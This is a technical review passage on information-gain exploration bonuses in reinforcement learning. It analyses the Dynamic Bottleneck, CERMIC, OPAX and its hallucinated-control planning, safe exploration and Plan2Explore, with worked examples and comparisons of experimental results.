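The second theorem covers tabular problems, those with a finite list of states and actions. The feature vector is then a 1 in the position of the current state–action pair and 0 elsewhere, Λ is diagonal, and x is simply 1/(N + λ), where N is the number of visits to the pair. When N is large, log(1 + x) is close to x, and the ideal bonus is about

√(|S|/2) / √(N + λ),

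where |S| is the number of states. With 50 states and λ = 1, this is 1 after 24 visits and 0.5 after 99. Older count-based methods reward the agent in the same proportion to 1/√N.

Under these assumptions, the information gain depends on how often the agent has tried a state-action pair, not on what happened. Assuming unit noise everywhere means that a deterministic transition, which the agent could learn from one visit, gets the same bonus as a random one with the same visit count. The bonus still has the essential property of shrinking toward zero as data accumulate.

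### The computed bonus contains no uncertainty about the model

Both theorems depend on a probability distribution over W that narrows as data accumulates. VIME approximates such a distribution, but the Dynamic Bottleneck does not keep one.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the feature always be 1, the next state a single number, and λ = 1. After N visits, the true gain is ½ ln(1 + 1/(N + 1)). Suppose the trained network represents the same situation by a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 0.25. Its divergence from the standard Gaussian is ½ (4 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1) ≈ 2.32 nats, and N does not appear in the formula.

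| Earlier visits | True gain (nats) | Ideal bonus | Divergence (nats) | Computed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 2.32 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.32 | 1.52 |
| 9 | 0.048 | 0.22 | 2.32 | 1.52 |
| 99 | 0.0050 | 0.071 | 2.32 | 1.52 |

This comparison comes from analyzing the equations, not from measurements. It assumes a fixed representation, which training may change, but the equations also limit how far training can lower the bonus.

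The average squared bonus over the training data is the compression term I_upper, which is at least as large as the information Z carries about the current state and action. That information is in turn at least as large as the information Z carries about the next state. The bonus must therefore remain substantial on average when a model predicts well in a varied environment. In the earlier example of the door and the coin, the best representation retains the door's position, which is 0.69 nats of information. The agent would still receive an average squared bonus of at least 0.69 long after learning that the door never moves.

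This leftover comes from replacing g_margin with a standard Gaussian. If only one parameter setting were plausible, g_margin would equal g, and a bonus computed with g_margin would be zero, as it should be for an agent with nothing left to learn. The leftover is information about the current situation, not about the model. *Information is Power* (2021), which designs rewards from an agent's beliefs about hidden states, makes a similar distinction between information gain about the latent state and information gain about the model.

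### How training can still lower the bonus

The compression term pulls the representation of every training transition toward the standard Gaussian, and it does so more often for common transitions. Kim and colleagues say that in Curiosity-Bottleneck, compression lowers the bonus and the need to predict often raises it. They justify their bonus as a code length, because an efficient code gives short descriptions to common observations and long ones to rare observations.

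In an idealised case where the reference distribution matched the average representation exactly and no two situations had overlapping representations, the code length (the divergence) for a situation would be −ln p, where p is its share of the training data. A situation that makes up half the data would earn 0.69 nats, and one that makes up a thousandth would earn 6.9. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would leave both values unchanged but cut the true information gain to roughly a tenth.

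Such a bonus could still drive useful exploration. The Dynamic Bottleneck trains only on the latest round of play, so when the policy starts to seek out a rare situation, that situation becomes common in the data and its bonus tends to fall. The agent then has an incentive to go elsewhere. It may also have an incentive to return once the situation is rare again, even if it learned everything there the first time. Dividing the bonuses by a running estimate of their scale tends to undo any decline that affects all situations equally.

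Kim and colleagues' test on clothing images fits this account, but it cannot show whether the divergence reflects how rare a class is or how little the model knows about it, because removing images of one class reduced both their number and their share of the total. Separating the two would require enlarging the whole dataset while keeping the class proportions fixed, then checking whether the divergence fell.

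### Evidence from image classifiers

Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) used the same kind of divergence to detect images unlike those in the training data. In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, they trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and tested it with handwritten digits mixed in. They report the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The divergence scored 0.927. The prediction entropy of an ordinary network scored 0.732, or 0.889 after a standard correction to the network's confidence. On clothing images flipped left to right, a subtler change, the divergence scored only 0.687.

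Their examples also show that the score responds to how unusual an input is. A handbag with an unusually long handle had a high divergence even though the network classified it as a handbag with certainty.

Results on harder images are worse. In *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether they could recognise that photographs of house numbers were unlike the training data. An information-bottleneck network whose reference distribution was a mixture of ten Gaussians scored 0.715, compared with 0.956 for a plain network and 0.97 for an ensemble of five. Apostolopoulou and colleagues argue that a single distribution usually cannot represent complex training data. Their own method, which measures divergence from ten reference Gaussians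 fitted to the training images by a different procedure, scored 0.986.

So the divergence can be a good sign of unfamiliarity if the reference fits the data. Alemi and colleagues learned their reference, a mixture of 200 Gaussians in three dimensions. The Dynamic Bottleneck uses one fixed Gaussian in 128 dimensions and relies on the encoder to arrange familiar situations around it. These results come from classification, though, so they do not show how the bonus behaves in a game.

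### Eighteen Atari games

Bai and colleagues trained agents on 18 Atari games without task reward, using three random seeds for each method. The main baselines were ICM (which rewards prediction error on features related to the agent's own actions), an ensemble-disagreement method, and Curiosity-Bottleneck.

| Condition | Dynamic Bottleneck best in | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 15 of 18 | near-random scores in Solaris, Centipede and Time Pilot |
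| Boxes of noise | 17 of 18 | fails on Breakout; lower scores in Gopher and Wizard of Wor |
| Noise on every pixel | 15 of 18 | little effect on any method, except in Breakout |
| Sticky actions | 15 of 18 | slow start in Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down |

Ranking first in a game means little if the agent does no better than random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, a hard exploration game outside the 18, every method scored zero, though the Dynamic Bottleneck agent learned to get halfway through the first room.

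In Tennis the method did worse than prediction-error methods such as ICM. Bai and colleagues suggest that prediction error happens to suit this game because it rises when the ball moves fast or the agent hits it in a tricky direction, which is also good play. Likewise, in the games where the Dynamic Bottleneck won, a high score shows that the bonus led the agent to events that earn points, but these need not be the ones from which it learns most about the dynamics.

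The boxes of noise are the hardest test of the filter. ICM did worse in most games, and the disagreement method scored lower in some, such as Crazy Climber and Kangaroo, and became unstable in others. RE3, which rewards the entropy of visited states, did reasonably well on ordinary screens but dropped sharply with boxes, since fresh noise makes every state look different. On Breakout with boxes, both ICM and the Dynamic Bottleneck failed. The ball is only a few pixels wide and the boxes often cover it, so the image lacks information the model needs, which no choice of bonus could restore.

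Sticky actions make the dynamics themselves random, because at each step the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. ICM's scores fell considerably, but those of the Dynamic Bottleneck, RE3 and the disagreement method did not. Noise on individual pixels slightly raised the Dynamic Bottleneck's scores in Gravitar and Ms. Pac-Man, perhaps because it acted like data augmentation, which alters training images so that a network generalises better.

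Bai and colleagues also plotted the bonus over a full game played by a trained agent. In Gopher, nearly all of the 16 peaks they examined came when the gopher broke through to the surface, a rare event that gives the agent a chance to score. In Breakout, the peaks came when the ball hit bricks, bounced off the paddle, or went through a tunnel to the top of the wall. They take this as evidence that the bonus picks out informative transitions. But by the end of training the agent has broken many bricks, and one more seems unlikely to teach it much, although each new arrangement of bricks is slightly unfamiliar. Most frames of Breakout show a ball in flight, so the peaks fit a measure of rarity at least as well as a measure of information gain.

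### What the comparisons can establish

Three seeds are too few to rank two methods in a single game. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other about one time in twenty by chance, so some such results are likely across 18 games and several rivals. The overall count is much stronger evidence. Four equally good methods would each come first in four or five games, so coming first in 15 is very unlikely to be chance. Tuning may still explain part of the result, because two of the Dynamic Bottleneck's loss weights vary with the game and the type of noise, which is an advantage if the rivals had no similar adjustment.

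The choice of baselines matters more. Curiosity-Bottleneck ran without the task reward it needs to recognise distractions, and ICM's design makes it vulnerable to random dynamics. Bai and colleagues left out Random Network Distillation (RND), a standard method that rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, saying that disagreement performs comparably. The baselines in *CIG* (2026), a later work on information-gain exploration, include ICM, RND, disagreement and E3B, which measures novelty within the current episode. Bai and colleagues also tried the earlier novelty-search method based on the information bottleneck, but could not get it to work without its detailed settings.

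The disagreement method is the most relevant comparison because it is designed to measure epistemic uncertainty directly. It used features from a fixed convolutional network, which cannot learn to ignore boxes of noise, while the Dynamic Bottleneck learned its features. The disagreement method may have performed worse because of its features rather than its bonus. Training an ensemble on the Dynamic Bottleneck's representation would have separated the two explanations, but Bai and colleagues do not report doing this.

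The Dynamic Bottleneck ablations, all on the game Alien, change the representation and keep the bonus formula. The most informative one removes the compression term. The agent then did about as well as before on the ordinary screen, and did worse only when the screen contained boxes of noise. Yet compression is the stated reason for comparing the representation with a standard Gaussian, and nothing else in the loss pulls the average representation toward that Gaussian. Filtering out noise evidently needs compression, but good exploration on a clean screen does not depend on the argument that links the bonus to information gain.

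In that ablation, I_upper first rose and then fell, although no term in the loss penalized it. Bai and colleagues interpret this as the network compressing its input on its own. Since I_upper is the average squared bonus, its fall is also direct evidence that the bonus can decline during training. The curve does not show whether the bonus declined most where the agent had learned most.

### Reuse in a multi-agent system

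Pan, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Wonder Wins Ways*, applied both the derivation and the substitution to teams of agents that see only part of their surroundings and cannot communicate. Their system, CERMIC, trains a similar bottleneck and adds a model of what the other agents intend, which adjusts the compression term. To such an agent, its teammates' behaviour can look like noise even when it carries useful information about the task.

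The ideal reward in CERMIC is the square root of the divergence between the beliefs about the parameters after a transition and those before it. Pan and colleagues use the same Bayesian linear regression to relate this reward to the upper-confidence bonus, and they obtain the same factor of √2. Their proof sets the divergence equal to the drop in entropy, but the two are equal only on average. In the one-dimensional example after one visit, the entropy drops by 0.20 nats regardless of the next outcome. The divergence is 0.04 nats if that outcome matches the prediction exactly and 0.70 nats if it lies two standard deviations away. The bounds therefore apply to the expected reward and can fail on a single transition.

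They too compute the reward with one trained network and a standard Gaussian. They expect the reward to fall as uncertainty falls, and show it declining over one episode of Balance, a task in which agents carry an object to a goal together. But their published algorithm updates the network only after the episode ends, so the network had not yet learned anything from that episode. The decline must come from the situations the agents were in or from their memory of one another.

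Pan and colleagues also tested the original Dynamic Bottleneck bonus by adding it to the task reward of MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. Across 15 tasks, most of them with sparse rewards, it did better than plain MAPPO in nine and worse in six. On Transport the score rose from 0.23 to 0.51, while on Balance it fell from 60.3 to 55.2. Several of the other differences are tiny, and they don't report the spread between runs for this comparison. CERMIC uses nearly the same bonus and the same MAPPO learner, but it beat the original bonus in all 15 tasks, so its additions to the representation's training seem to matter more than the form of the bonus.

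We would expect the six losses if the bonus sometimes stayed high after the agents had learned the dynamics, because it would then keep competing with the task reward. Pan and colleagues instead attribute the losses to the other agents' behaviour, which they argue keeps distracting the learner late in training. In Balance, each agent's contribution under the Dynamic Bottleneck bonus was 12.3 with two agents and 12.1 with eight, while under CERMIC it rose from 14.4 to 17.3.

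## Planning toward the uncertainty of a Gaussian-process model with OPAX

An agent with a Gaussian-process dynamics model can look for informative situations in advance, whereas a Dynamic Bottleneck agent has to come across them by chance. To reach the state with the largest variance, the Gaussian-process agent has to take a series of actions whose effects it cannot yet predict reliably. If a pendulum hangs at rest, for example, the agent has to swing it upright with limited motor commands.

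OPAX (Optimistic Active eXploration), which Sukhija and colleagues introduced in 2023, plans a whole trajectory at a time toward states where the GP is uncertain. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the GP's uncertainty shrinks to zero everywhere the agent can reach.

### Planning along the mean prediction

Buisson-Fenet, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamics*, begin with the easier problem of placing sensors in a building. Every location is available at any time, so the 63% guarantee still holds for the rule of always picking the most uncertain one. Their first method applies this rule to moving systems. The agent finds the most uncertain state and action anywhere, computes a sequence of M commands that should bring it to that state, and then takes the action.

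This works less well for an agent than for sensors. The chosen state may be more than M steps away, and the agent may miss it because it computes its commands from an imperfect model. The method also doesn't account for anything the agent learns on the way. The 63% guarantee holds only if there are finitely many candidate points and the agent reaches each one it selects.

Their second method chooses the destination and the route together. It looks for the M actions that maximise

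Σᵢ ½ log(2πe·σ²(x̂ᵢ, aᵢ)), with x̂ᵢ₊₁ = μ(x̂ᵢ, aᵢ).

Each term is the entropy of the GP's belief about one transition. The planner treats the mean prediction μ as if it were the true dynamics. In the receding-horizon variant, the agent takes only the first action, updates the GP and plans again. Replanning this often takes a lot of computation and can make the agent abandon a long manoeuvre halfway. In the plan-and-apply variant, the agent carries out all M actions before it updates the GP.

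The entropy of the belief differs from the information gain because it leaves out the noise. With a noise variance of 0.01, reducing σ² from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the entropy by 1.15 nats but the information gain by only 0.04. A sum of entropies therefore heavily penalises a route that passes through a state the agent already knows very well, even though the agent gives up almost no information by taking it.

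Buisson-Fenet and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated systems. They planned 15 steps ahead on four systems and 10 on the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot with 18 state dimensions and six motors. They gave every method the same number of data points and measured the learned model's error over a fixed region of states and actions. The greedy method is the same planner with M = 1. Random switching, a standard test signal in engineering, flips each motor command between two values at random. The table gives the final error, averaged over 10 runs for the receding-horizon method and 100 for the others.

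| Method | Pendulum | Two-link arm | Double pendulum on a cart | Unicycle | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receding horizon | 1.4 | 5.2 | 1.79 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Plan and apply | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.79 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Separate search and control | 5.8 | 6.9 | 2.03 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Random switching | 5.7 | 5.2 | 2.00 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Greedy, one step ahead | 9.9 | 11.3 | 1.92 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Planning ahead matters most on the pendulum, where the greedy agent visited 10.5% of the region and the receding-horizon agent 46.4%. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth to gain height, and starting to swing offers little benefit to a planner that looks only one step ahead. On the two-link arm, random switching did as well as planning, which Buisson-Fenet and colleagues attribute to dynamics that are close to linear in the motor torques. On the unicycle, the differences among the first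 four methods are smaller than the spread between runs. Visiting more of the region did not always give a better model. On the half-cheetah, the greedy agent visited slightly more of it than the plan-and-apply agent but ended with a larger error.

### The OPAX objective

Sukhija and colleagues want a model that is accurate wherever the agent can go, so that the agent can later use it for tasks that nobody had specified during exploration. There is no task reward while it explores. Ideally the agent would choose its policies for all N episodes together, to maximise the total information they yield, but this is a hard planning problem even when the dynamics are known. OPAX instead chooses one episode at a time. Given the data D so far, the objective is

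max over π of E[ I(f_τ; y_τ | D) ],

where τ is the trajectory of T steps that policy π produces, f_τ holds the values of the true dynamics at the points along it, and y_τ holds the next states the agent observes.

This is the joint information in the whole trajectory, and it is awkward to plan for. How much the tenth step is worth depends on which states the agent visited in the first nine, whereas standard planning and reinforcement-learning algorithms expect a separate reward for each step. The paper's Lemma 1 replaces the joint information with an upper bound that has this form:

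I(f_τ; y_τ | D) ≤ ½ Σₜ Σⱼ log(1 + σⱼ²(zₜ)/s²).

The sums run over the steps t and the dimensions j of the state, and s² is the noise variance.

The proof has two steps. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the agent's beliefs about f_τ. Its diagonal holds the epistemic variances σⱼ²(zₜ), and its other entries describe how the beliefs about different points vary together. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so the gain is at most ½ log|I + Σ/s²|. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant is at most the product of the matrix's diagonal entries. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, with one term per time step and dimension. For a GP, the first step is exact because the beliefs are already Gaussian, but the second ignores all correlations between the points on the trajectory.

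Each episode of OPAX then goes as follows:

1. The agent finds the policy that maximises the expected sum on its current model, with the variances fixed at their present values.
2. It runs the policy in the real environment for T steps.
3. It adds the T transitions to its data and updates the GP.

Sukhija and colleagues also tried dropping the logarithm and rewarding the agent with the epistemic uncertainty directly, as earlier work on ensemble disagreement does. This reduced uncertainty about as well as the logarithmic reward and led to similar performance on later tasks. They keep the logarithm partly because it extends naturally to noise that varies from place to place.

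### Counting the same information twice

The bound can be very loose. Suppose a trajectory visits one point twice, and the epistemic variance there is 100 times the noise variance. As in the earlier GP example, the two visits together provide about 2.65 nats of information, with only 0.34 coming from the second. The sum omits the off-diagonal entries of Σ, so it includes the full 2.31 nats for each visit, or 4.62 in total. If the agent stayed at the point for 50 steps, it would gain about 4.26 nats, but the sum would be 115.

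The overcount grows as the points get closer together. With an RBF kernel and the same variances, two points half a length-scale apart jointly provide 3.89 nats of information, and two points a full length-scale apart provide 4.39. The bound is 4.62 nats in both cases. It is therefore loosest when the agent moves only a small fraction of a length-scale per step, as a robot does when its time steps are short.

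The overcount can also change which plan ranks highest. Suppose one plan visits the point above twice, while another visits it once and then goes to an uncorrelated point where the ratio is 80 instead of 100. The second plan yields 2.31 + 2.20 ≈ 4.50 nats, and the sum is correct for this plan because the two points are uncorrelated. But the sum ranks the first plan higher, at 4.62 nats, although that plan yields only 2.65.

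Such a mistake wastes steps but does not trap the agent, because the GP's variance at the repeated point drops after the episode and the next plan leads elsewhere. The convergence proof still holds with a loose upper bound, because if the bound goes to zero, the true gain must too. Avoiding the waste within an episode would require a bonus that scores the points of a trajectory jointly.

### Hallucinated controls

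To maximise the sum, the agent has to predict where each policy would take it. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues use the GP's mean for this. Sukhija and colleagues argue that errors in the mean then carry over into the plan. For example, if the mean wrongly predicts that no action leads to some region, the agent never plans to go there and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

OPAX plans optimistically instead, with a method that Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, developed for agents pursuing a task reward. Their algorithm is called H-UCRL, for hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning. An optimistic agent picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable dynamics the data still allow. Searching over all the allowed dynamics is intractable in general, so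 Curi and colleagues write the predicted next state as

x̂ₜ₊₁ = μ(x̂ₜ, aₜ) + β·σ(x̂ₜ, aₜ)·hₜ + wₜ.

Here wₜ is the noise, and hₜ contains one number between −1 and 1 for each dimension of the state. The constant β sets the width of a confidence band around the mean. With hₜ = 0 the next state is the mean prediction, and with hₜ = 1 it is the top of the band in every dimension.

The planner chooses hₜ just as it chooses the action, and hₜ can move the predicted next state anywhere within the model's uncertainty band. Curi and colleagues call these extra inputs hallucinated controls. The planner incurs no penalty for using them. Because they are treated as additional actions, an ordinary planner can solve the optimistic problem. In the real environment, the agent carries out only the real actions.

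For example, suppose an agent moves along a line. Its model is well trained for positions below 0.6, where the ratio of epistemic to noise variance is 0.1, but has no data beyond 0.6, where the ratio is 100. For a push to the right, the model predicts a next position of 0.5 with σ = 0.1. A planner that follows the mean predicts that the agent will land at 0.5 and gain ½ ln 1.1 ≈ 0.05 nats from its next observation. With β = 2, the band runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so the optimistic planner sets h = 1 and predicts a position of 0.7 and a gain of 2.31 nats. It therefore tries the push. If the agent lands at 0.5, the observation narrows the band for that action. Once σ falls below 0.05, the band no longer extends past 0.6, and the planner no longer predicts a large gain from the push.

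The convergence proof uses the same reasoning. If the true dynamics lie within the band, they correspond to some setting of the hallucinated controls, so the optimistic plan's predicted value is at least as high as the best policy could achieve. The real trajectory may achieve less, but Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, the shortfall is at most proportional to β times the sum of the epistemic uncertainties at the points the agent visited. A large shortfall therefore means that the agent passed through places where it was very uncertain, and it has just collected data there.

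Curi and colleagues tested optimistic exploration on a task that rewarded an agent for holding a pendulum upright and penalised it for using the motor. Without the penalty, every method learned the swing-up. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an agent that maximised its average reward over the plausible models succeeded only some of the time, and with a weight of 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded reliably. Averaged over the plausible models, the reward for trying to swing up was too small to outweigh the penalty, so the other agents learned to do nothing. H-UCRL still tried because its optimism required the swing to work in only one plausible model. On two robot-arm tasks whose rewards guided the arm smoothly to its goal, all the methods did equally well.

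Planning with hallucinated controls adds one control for every dimension of the state. For the half-cheetah, which has 18 state dimensions and six motors, the planner chooses 24 numbers per step instead of six. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, call this prohibitive for high-dimensional problems. In their experiments with GP models, H-UCRL took roughly three times as much computing time as a method that plans on the mean and adds the uncertainty to the reward. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) reduces the computation by drawing random candidates for the next state from within the band and keeping the one with the highest reward. This avoids the search over hallucinated controls, but it selects for reward one step at a time, so it can miss a state that leads to higher reward later.

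### What the convergence theorem assumes

The theorem for GPs depends on the noise, on the smoothness of the dynamics and on the reliability of the confidence band.

The noise must be Gaussian and independent from step to step, with a variance that the agent knows. Each dimension of the dynamics must also lie in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the GP's kernel, with a norm of at most some constant B. This space consists of weighted sums of the kernel centred at different points, and the limits of such sums. The norm measures how rough a function is relative to the kernel, so bounding it rules out dynamics that vary much faster than the kernel. With an RBF kernel, every function in the space is infinitely differentiable, so the space excludes the dynamics of a bouncing ball or a foot striking the ground if the simulator treats the impact as a sudden jump.

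The band must be calibrated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality

|μⱼ(z) − fⱼ(z)| ≤ β·σⱼ(z)

has to hold for every input z, every dimension j and every episode at once. For a GP this follows from the RKHS assumption, provided that β is large enough. For neural networks it has to be assumed, or approximated by adjusting the uncertainty estimates afterwards.

Under these assumptions, Sukhija and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, after N episodes of T steps,

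max over π of E[ max over z in τ of Σⱼ ½σⱼ²(z) ] ≤ C · β_N · T^(3/2) · √(Γ_N/N),

where C is a constant. The left side takes the most uncertain point on a trajectory, averages it over the noise, and considers the policy for which this average is largest. When it is small, no policy can lead the agent to a place where the model is still very uncertain, except with low probability.

Γ_N is the maximum information gain, which Srinivas and colleagues introduced for optimising unknown functions. It is the largest value of ½ log|I + K/s²| over all possible sets of points in N episodes of data, and it measures how much there is to learn about a function with the given kernel. If observations at some points reveal a lot about all the others, Γ_N grows slowly and the agent soon has little left to learn. Sukhija and colleagues take their growth rates for Γ_N from *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds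 in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020). In the table, d is the total number of state and action dimensions.

| Kernel | Growth of Γ_N |
|---|---|
| Linear | d · log N |
| RBF | (log N)^(d+1) |
| Matérn with smoothness ν | N^(d/(2ν+d)), times a power of log N |

Since β_N grows in proportion to √Γ_N, the right side of the theorem behaves like Γ_N/√N. This goes to zero for the linear and RBF kernels in any number of dimensions. The Matérn kernel allows rougher functions, and the bound goes to zero only if ν is greater than d/2. With the common choice ν = 5/2, the state and action can have at most four dimensions in total.

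The theorem is about the long run. A pendulum with two state dimensions and one action has d = 3, so with an RBF kernel the bound varies as (log N)⁴/√N. This expression rises until N = e⁸, or about 3,000 episodes, then falls, and after a million episodes it is still about half its peak. The constants and the true Γ_N may be more favourable, but the theorem does not explain why agents in the experiments learn a pendulum in far fewer episodes.

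For sub-Gaussian noise, a broader class whose extreme values are no more likely than a Gaussian's, the bound contains β_N to the power T instead of β_N. With β_N = 2 and T = 50 steps, the factor grows from 2 to about 10¹⁵. Gaussian noise helps because it spreads out the possible next states. If the predicted and true next states are close together, their distributions largely overlap, so the agent's expected outcomes from there are similar. Without this argument, the proof has to bound how far two separate trajectories drift apart. In a linear system where each step multiplies the state by 1.2, a small initial gap grows about 9,000-fold in 50 steps. The sub-Gaussian bound still goes to zero for the linear and RBF kernels, but no longer for the Matérn kernel.

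Sukhija and colleagues also extend the guarantee to later tasks. After enough episodes, a policy chosen to do well even under the least favourable dynamics in the band is close to optimal. The error bound shrinks with the fourth root of Γ_N/N, so halving the bound would take 16 times as many episodes even if β_N and Γ_N stayed constant.

In practice, researchers choose the band's scaling constants by rule of thumb because guaranteed bands for GPs are generally too conservative, as Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) note in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*. Most of the OPAX experiments fix β at 1 or 2. Under a Gaussian belief, a band extending two standard deviations to each side contains the true value at a single point about 95% of the time, which is far weaker than containing it at all points and in all episodes together. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the optimistic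 exploration in these experiments.

### Pendulums, swimmers and a running robot

The experiments compare OPAX with a random policy and with two planners that maximize the same bonus without optimism. One plans with the model's mean prediction, as Buisson-Fenet and colleagues do. The other draws each predicted next state at random from the model. Because the bonus is the same, any difference among the three planners comes from how they predict future states.

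On the pendulum, Sukhija and colleagues sampled reachable states and actions and tracked the largest remaining uncertainty over ten random seeds. They did this with both GPs and ensembles of neural networks. All three planners reduced the uncertainty faster than random actions did. With GPs, the case closest to the theorem's assumptions, the three performed about equally well, so the optimism that the proof requires made no visible difference. With ensembles, OPAX reached slightly lower uncertainty slightly sooner.

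The action-penalty experiment suggests a possible reason. The agent's reward in that experiment was zero until the pendulum was nearly upright, so the mean prediction gave it no reason to try swinging the pendulum up. An exploration bonus, by contrast, is positive wherever the model is uncertain, which is almost everywhere early in learning. A planner that uses the mean prediction can therefore move from one uncertain state to the next without assuming favourable dynamics.

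The researchers then tested whether the learned models were useful for tasks. Every few episodes, they gave the agent a reward function it had not seen during exploration and had it plan with the model's mean prediction, without further practice on the task. There were eight tasks:

- swinging a pendulum up, and keeping it hanging down;
- driving a car out of a valley;
- reaching a target with an arm;
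- swimming toward a target, and away from it;
- running forward and backward with the half-cheetah.

The experiments used ensembles for all the tasks and also tested the swing-up with a GP. Over ten seeds, all three planners did much better than random exploration, which never solved the car task. The planner that drew its predictions at random was slightly worse than the other two on that task. OPAX did well throughout, but the results again support planning toward uncertainty more than they support doing so optimistically.

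H-UCRL was a useful comparison because it explored with a task reward. OPAX matched it on every task for which H-UCRL had trained, although OPAX saw no reward while exploring. On three tasks that were new to H-UCRL, H-UCRL did considerably worse than all the exploration methods. An agent that practises only running forward collects little data about running backward, so its model predicts backward running poorly. Each score is the method's best from any episode, so the scores don't show any later decline.

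### A robot arm with four blocks

The largest test used a simulated robot arm with a gripper and four loose blocks, which together have 58 state dimensions. The agent controls the gripper with only four numbers, three to move it through space and one to open and close it. With hallucinated controls for every state dimension, the planner would have had to choose 62 numbers at each step.

Sukhija and colleagues used a simplified version of OPAX here. At each step, the planner picks one of the five networks in the ensemble and uses its prediction as the next state, instead of choosing a point in a continuous band. It chooses the networks and actions together to maximise the summed logarithm of the disagreement. The planner is still optimistic because it can use whichever network's prediction leads to greater uncertainty, but it has only five predictions to choose from. The simulation has no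 noise, so the formula does not divide by a noise variance, and a small constant inside the logarithm keeps it finite when the networks agree.

After exploring freely, the agents had to pick and place blocks, throw them, and flip them. OPAX was at least on par with the best of the other methods on all three tasks. Those methods included CEE-US, which explores using disagreement between predicted trajectories and had the best previously reported results in this environment. The experiment used only three seeds, too few to detect small differences. All the methods used plain neural networks to save computing time. The original CEE-US used graph networks, which treat each block as a separate object and perform better. The test shows that planning toward disagreement scales to 58 dimensions, but it provides little evidence about GPs or the full confidence band.

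### Exploring without breaking things

An agent that seeks out the states it knows least about may damage itself or its surroundings. *ActSafe* (2024) tested exploration of a pendulum under safety constraints, with GPs as the dynamics models. OPAX covered the state space well but violated the constraints while learning. The paper's own method also covered it well, without violating them. It uses the model's uncertainty both as a bonus for exploring and as a safety margin to avoid any action that might plausibly break a constraint. A version without the margin, which planned on the model's mean prediction alone, was also unsafe.

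*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) combines safety constraints with a simpler exploration objective. Its planner sums the GP's standard deviations over the state dimensions and the steps of a single nominal trajectory, with no logarithm and no hallucinated controls. The constraints must hold for a set of states around that trajectory, so uncertainty about where the system might end up affects which plans the agent may use, but not how much information it expects from them.

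## Scoring whole trajectories with neural-network ensembles

Neural-network ensembles have largely replaced Gaussian processes for agents that learn from camera images. Plan2Explore, introduced in 2020, enabled image-based agents to plan toward ensemble disagreement. Like OPAX, it scores each step of a plan separately, so it can count the same information more than once. In *CIG*, published in May 2026, Tim Joseph and colleagues present Conditional Information Gain (CIG), which scores each step given the earlier steps of the same plan.

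### Why exact Gaussian processes stop short of images

The standard method for exact GP predictions takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, which limits it to about 10,000 observations, according to Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2025) in *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project*. A CIG agent stores up to a million transitions, a hundred times as many. At that size, the standard method would take a million times as long, and the kernel matrix alone would fill about 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Iterative solvers need much less time and memory, and the one that Rathore and colleagues developed handled more than 300 million observations. The amount of data therefore no longer rules out using a GP, but an exploring agent would have to repeat the calculation many times.

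The kernel is the harder problem because most kernels measure similarity by the straight-line distance between two inputs, which *Deep Kernel Learning* (2015) calls especially problematic in high dimensions. Suppose a black screen of 64 by 64 pixels shows a white ball of three by three pixels. Moving the ball three pixels sideways changes 18 pixels, and so does moving it to the far side of the screen. Both moves give a distance of √18 ≈ 4.2, so under an RBF kernel the two new images are equally similar to the old one. Brightening the background by a tenth of the full range gives a distance of about 6.4, more than any movement of the ball. *Deep Kernel Learning* addresses this by passing the inputs through a neural network before applying the kernel. Ensemble methods also learn their features, but they don't use a GP.

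### Plan2Explore: disagreement in imagined trajectories

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) rewarded an agent with the variance among five networks' predictions of the next state. This bonus depends only on the current state and action, so the agent can compute it for an imagined transition. Pathak and colleagues used this property over short horizons and left longer plans to future work, because predicting many steps ahead from images was still difficult.

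In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) obtained the longer plans from a world model, a dynamics model that works on compact latent states instead of images. An encoder turns each image into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. A recurrent network combines the embedding with the previous latent state and action to give the current latent state. Another part of the model predicts the next latent state without seeing the next image, so the agent can imagine long sequences with little computation.

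Plan2Explore adds five small networks to a world model. Each predicts the next image's embedding from a latent state and an action, and the variance among the five predictions is the bonus. The agent trains the world model and the five networks on all its data. It then trains a policy on imagined trajectories to maximise the sum of future bonuses, using Dreamer, which learns both a policy and estimates of future reward inside the world model. The agent runs this policy in the real environment, adds the new data and repeats the process.

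Sekar and colleagues derive the bonus from information gain. They treat the five networks as equally likely hypotheses with the same fixed noise variance, so the aleatoric term is constant. The remaining term is the entropy of a mixture of five Gaussians, which has no convenient formula, so they replace it with the variance of the five means. Plan2Explore therefore omits the logarithm in the Gaussian formula and gives very uncertain places much more weight than that formula would.

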